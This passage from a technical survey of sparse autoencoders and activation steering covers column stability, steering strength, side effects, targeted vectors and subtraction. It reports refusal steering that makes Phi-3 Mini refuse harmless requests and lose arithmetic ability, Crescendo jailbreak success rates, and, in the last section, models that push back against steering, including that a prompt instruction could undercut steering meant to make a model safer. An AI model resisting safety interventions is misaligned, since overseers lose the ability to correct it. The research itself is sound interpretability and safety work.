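The L1 penalty produces the most repeatable columns but the worst reconstructions. It also favors columns that merge several concepts, so repeatability doesn't prove that each column represents only one. Longer training improves repeatability only up to a point. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable columns leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

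Another remedy is to pool the columns from several runs, discard near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and, after brief further training, got a more stable SAE that reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves agreement within a single run by requiring each latent's reading direction and column to have a dot product of 1.

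Only one of these attempts to stabilize training also tested steering. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. The columns were held at length 1, so the penalty in effect applied to the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of working latents found across three seeds rose from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also left about 90 percent of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still working in the SAE used for steering. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600.

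For the steering test, they drew 300 working latents at random from an SAE with the penalty and 300 from one without. They added each latent's column at a fixed strength of 5 while the model continued three prompts. GPT-5.1 then rated from 1 to 5 whether the steered text was closer to the latent's label than the unsteered text was. A 3 meant no difference, and a 4 or 5 counted as success.

The success rate was 6.3 percent without the penalty and 13.0 percent with it. Unlike the famous demonstrations, this test used a random sample of columns, and most failed. However, the model is tiny, and the test used a fixed steering strength, which will be wrong for some columns.

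The doubling is also uncertain. All 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had valid labels, but 115 from the other SAE didn't, and Jedryszek and Crook left them out. If those latents counted as failures, the other SAE's rate would be 8.0 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't test an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, which might steer just as well.

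## What happens as steering strength grows

Steering with a decoder column d requires choosing a strength α, the amount of d to add to the activations. If activations follow z = Ac and d is a concept's true direction, this choice should be easy, because the steered concept increases linearly with α and all other concepts stay constant.

### Straight lines inside, curves outside

Researchers usually measure how often a concept appears in the output, which can't keep rising in a straight line because a probability can't exceed 1. If the log odds of writing a word for the concept start at −4 and rise by 1 for each unit of steering strength α, the probability is 2 percent at α = 0, 12 percent at 2, 50 percent at 4, 88 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 8. Perfect linearity would produce this S-shaped curve at the last layer, and the curve explains why weak steering often seems to do nothing.

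Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive such a curve for a simplified, perfectly trained model steered with a difference-in-means vector. Unlike the probability of the concept as a whole, the probability of most single tokens rises, peaks and then falls as tokens with faster-growing scores overtake them, as in the earlier table of straight-line scores. Tokens outside the concept reach their peak before tokens inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept dominates but several words are still likely.

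When the steering strength α is near zero, the model's average loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to α², so halving the strength cuts the increase to a quarter. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small push in either direction can only raise it. Tests on eleven language models mostly gave the predicted shapes, though the concept's curve sometimes deviated where punctuation became the most likely output.

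At very large strengths, normalization makes steering weaken everything else in the activation, even if the column is perfect. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and MLP step, and again before the output. For example, an activation might have 3 units of the steered concept and 4 of another at right angles to it. Rescaled to length 1, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10 units of the first concept gives (13, 4), which rescales to (0.96, 0.29). The second concept still has 4 units in the residual stream, but the later layers receive little more than a third of what they did before. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α keeps growing, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. The loss then levels off, because the model makes the same prediction for every text.

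### Searching for a usable strength

In a 2025 attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower, only a narrow range of strengths worked. The chosen latent was in layer 15 of 32, and its highest natural value was 4.77. Multiplying that value by 5 to 10, as reported for Claude, would give strengths of about 25 to 50, but nearly anything above 20 produced gibberish.

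The search for a steering strength started from the typical length of an activation, which in this model is roughly the layer number, so about 15 at layer 15. A strength of 50 would have added a vector more than three times as long as the activation. The search then covered strengths up to about the activation's length on 50 prompts, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2, as in AxBench.

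At low strengths, the answers were normal and didn't mention the tower. At about half the activation's length, they began to mention it, while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the mentions stopped and the model wrote "E E E E". At the best strength, about twice the latent's highest natural value, the answers scored roughly 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. In a larger test with 400 prompts, the harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower.

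The right strength also depended on the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it repeated itself. But when the model was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and at 11 the model mentioned the tower. Clamping the latent instead of adding its column made the model mention the tower more often without hurting the other scores, and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower latents in four layers was only marginally better than steering with one.

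Half the activation's length is close to the 0.4 that Wang and colleagues used to screen latents in GPT-4o. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recommends stating strengths in these relative terms, because activation lengths vary between layers and models:

x′ = x + α‖x‖v

where v has length 1. In Llama, an absolute strength of 8 is about half the activation's length at layer 15 but nearly three times its length at layer 3.

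Late layers can be harder to steer. In Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues failed to raise refusals by the required amount for 2 of 75 latents at layer 20 and 46 of 100 at layer 36. They used the same absolute strengths at both layers, so larger activation norms at layer 36 may account for part of the difference. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the text broke down so often that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

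### Side effects within the safe range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 Claude 3 Sonnet latents related to social bias and political ideology, at steering factors from −20 to 20. It measured capabilities with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). For all 29 latents, accuracy fell only a little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The Golden Gate demonstration set its latent to ten times its highest value, which would be well outside that range if the two scales are the same.

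Steering affected more than one concept even when the factor stayed inside the range. As the factor for a latent labeled "gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score increased by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A reader couldn't tell from the label whether adding the column should make answers more or less biased, and would have no reason to expect a change in age bias.

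The political latents had similar effects. Over the same range, a latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the latent for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. The abortion latent's decoder column may contain some of the model's direction for opposing immigration, or it may contain none and the position on abortion may lead later layers to represent the speaker as conservative. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

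Some broad effects were beneficial. Steering toward a latent for multiple perspectives with a steering factor of 5 reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. But Anthropic tested only 29 latents out of millions, and in a preliminary comparison, prompting was about as selective as steering.

### Safer answers and worse arithmetic

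O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger drawback when they tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and found fewer than 100 latents active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidate latents to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts to see which increased refusals, and chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

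The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. WildGuard is a set of harmful and harmless requests, Crescendo is a jailbreak that builds up over several turns, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
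| Harmless WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering with a refusal latent predictably makes a model refuse more harmless requests, but it also makes the model worse at arithmetic, which is surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model gave more wrong answers on benchmarks, but they found no case in which it refused a question. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than any other. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the damage came from changing the latent and not from a poor reconstruction.

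Clamping a latent for philosophy sometimes lowered accuracy more than clamping one for refusal, so refusal itself was not the cause. It also led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 60 to 80 percent and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79 to 61 percent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt. This would avoid the losses on math problems, but the decoder column would still have side effects whenever steering is on.

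### Overlap, non-linear layers and unfamiliar activations

These failures have at least three possible causes, which respond differently to a change in strength. Duan gives a useful approximation for small strengths. If φⱼ(x) is the value of latent j in a later layer when the activation is x, adding αd changes it by about

α ∇φⱼ(x) · d

where the gradient ∇φⱼ(x) is the direction that raises latent j fastest from x.

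When concepts overlap, this dot product is nonzero even for latents unrelated to the label. As with any mixed column, the side effect and the intended effect then both grow in proportion to α. Lowering α weakens both, so removing the side effect requires a different vector. The shifts in age bias and immigration answers could be side effects of this kind, since they appeared at strengths that left general capabilities intact.

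Non-linear later layers make the gradient depend on x, so the same column can have different effects in different texts, even at low strength. Normalization is also non-linear, and it acts on every concept at once. The linear approximation gets worse as α grows. The GPT-2 columns that Duan picked as clean had fewer side effects for their size at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage faded at 2.

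The third cause is that strong steering produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds its account on the assumption that the rest of the network becomes less reliable as activations move farther from their usual region. Damage of this kind should be small up to some strength and then grow quickly. Phi-3 Mini fits that pattern. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12, an increase of a fifth, more than tripled the loss of MMLU accuracy, from 10 points to 33. A side effect proportional to α would have grown by only a fifth, and one proportional to α² by 44 percent. (Accuracy can also drop suddenly when a steady change finally tips many close answers, so this isn't proof.)

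The third cause depends on the second, because an unfamiliar activation would do no special harm in a network whose later layers were all linear. But it can be remedied separately, by steering less or by keeping activations near their usual region. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved paths help most where the usual region is strongly curved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that text from Qwen3.6-27B kept getting more unlikely, by one measure, as the strength of uniform steering grew. This did not happen with two methods that shift activations in a more controlled way.

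### Building a vector from its effects

Overlap and the later layers both change what a column does, so one remedy is to measure the results and choose a vector accordingly. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this in Gemma-2-2B. For each vector, they generated 896 short texts with steering and compared them with unsteered texts. They ran both sets back through the model and used an SAE to compute how much each latent's average value had changed:

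y = average code of steered texts − average code of unsteered texts

The list y describes what the model writes as well as what was added to its activations. For one latent that was active on month names, latents for digits and for parts of a year were among those that changed most. The month latent turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next. The largest increase was in a latent that is active on 45 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning.

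Chalnev and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50,000 columns from a larger SAE and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any vector v:

y ≈ vM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, is the direction that raises latent j fastest according to the formula. The list b contains the changes that tend to occur whichever vector someone adds, such as the rise in the very common latent. Multiplying M by b gives the direction that increases those shared side effects. The targeted vector for latent j follows the first direction and moves away from the second:

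s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

They added each vector at the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5, to make the measurements comparable, since some directions disturb the model much more than others. They then scaled s to length 1.

In the main test, the model was steered toward nine topics as it continued the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the topic and how coherent it was, and the score was the product of these two ratings, each between 0 and 1. The table shows scores at each method's best strength.

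| Topic | Difference-in-means | SAE column | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Weddings | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average of all nine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Steering with the London column never produced mentions of London, even at high strengths, but steering with a vector built using the same SAE did. This is strong evidence that the vector that best produces a concept in the output can differ from the decoder column of the latent that detects it. Like ReFT-r1, the method used to build the vector works by using information about the later layers, which ordinary SAE training leaves out.

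The targeted vectors still had a limited range. The topic rating for weddings peaked at about 0.77 and then fell. The rating for London passed 0.9, but at strengths above 160 the model wrote only about London's fashion shows and art exhibitions. The method also needs a latent for the target concept, so it can't steer toward concepts that the SAE missed.

### Subtracting a column

Steering vectors made by contrasting prompts subtract some concepts as well as adding others. Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs* uses an SAE to decompose two of Turner and colleagues' steering vectors for GPT-2-XL. For anger, the single most active latent worked better than the original vector, producing more angry text for the same damage to the model's predictions. For weddings, hand-picked latents with sensible labels worked much worse than the original. Subtracting the three to five most active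 latents specific to the negative prompt improved the vector drastically, though Conmy and Nanda weren't sure why.

An SAE's encoder can't represent such subtractions, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the example of the three columns in the plane, the vector −a₁ means one unit less of the first concept. Its dot products with the columns are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its code is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Anyone reading this code would conclude that the vector adds the second and third concepts and doesn't involve the first.

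*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) reports the same error in Gemma 2 2B, using a vector for corrigibility. Of the latents active on either set of contrasting prompts, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative set, so the vector should reduce them. The encoder can't represent this reduction because it can't assign negative values. The decoder column of one of these latents had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the column of another latent, which was rarely active on either set. The encoder gave the first latent a value of zero and made the second look important.

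The corrigibility vector was also much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias outweighed it. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, four of the five most active latents were the same as for the corrigibility vector, and the top one had a value of 89, compared with 95 for the corrigibility vector. Making the vector longer doesn't fix this. Normal activations have a large negative component along the top latent's reading direction, which the bias cancels, but subtracting one set of activations from another removes that component. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting one set of codes from the other, which allows negative values.

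The same geometry affects steering by subtraction. If an activation contains 1 unit of the first concept, subtracting a₁ removes it. Subtracting 3a₁ leaves −2a₁, which in the plane is the same vector as 2a₂ + 2a₃, so later layers process a shortage of the first concept and an excess of the other two identically. With thousands of columns, some of which point in nearly opposite directions, subtracting a large multiple of one column can steer the model toward an unintended concept.

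Clamping a latent to zero avoids this overshoot, provided that its value is accurate. Clamping it below zero may still work if the model uses both ends of the direction. For example, clamping the latent for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet to a negative value made the model ignore a bug, and "no error" is a meaningful opposite. The Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite, so we can't predict from the latent's label what adding a negative amount of its column would do.

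### Models that return to the question

The effect of steering can change partway through an answer. Steering curves usually don't show this because they plot one score for the whole answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary things while steering them with latents unrelated to the question. They set each latent's strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. With a latent for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the steering still on, gave a much better explanation, though it included a stray reference to optics.

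Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the nearly 7,900 unsteered responses contained a restart. The improved restarts were most common slightly below the usual steering strength, because weaker steering gave the model little to correct and stronger steering left it repeating itself.

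Off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart its answer, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of a steered answer to an unsteered copy of the model, the copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering therefore makes the correction harder.

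Reading its own corrected text only partly explains why the model stays on topic afterward. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction. The model's actual corrections scored 54.5. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while zeroing random latents had no such effect.

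An instruction in the prompt had a larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers in which it restarted rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. The same instruction could help a model resist hostile steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer.
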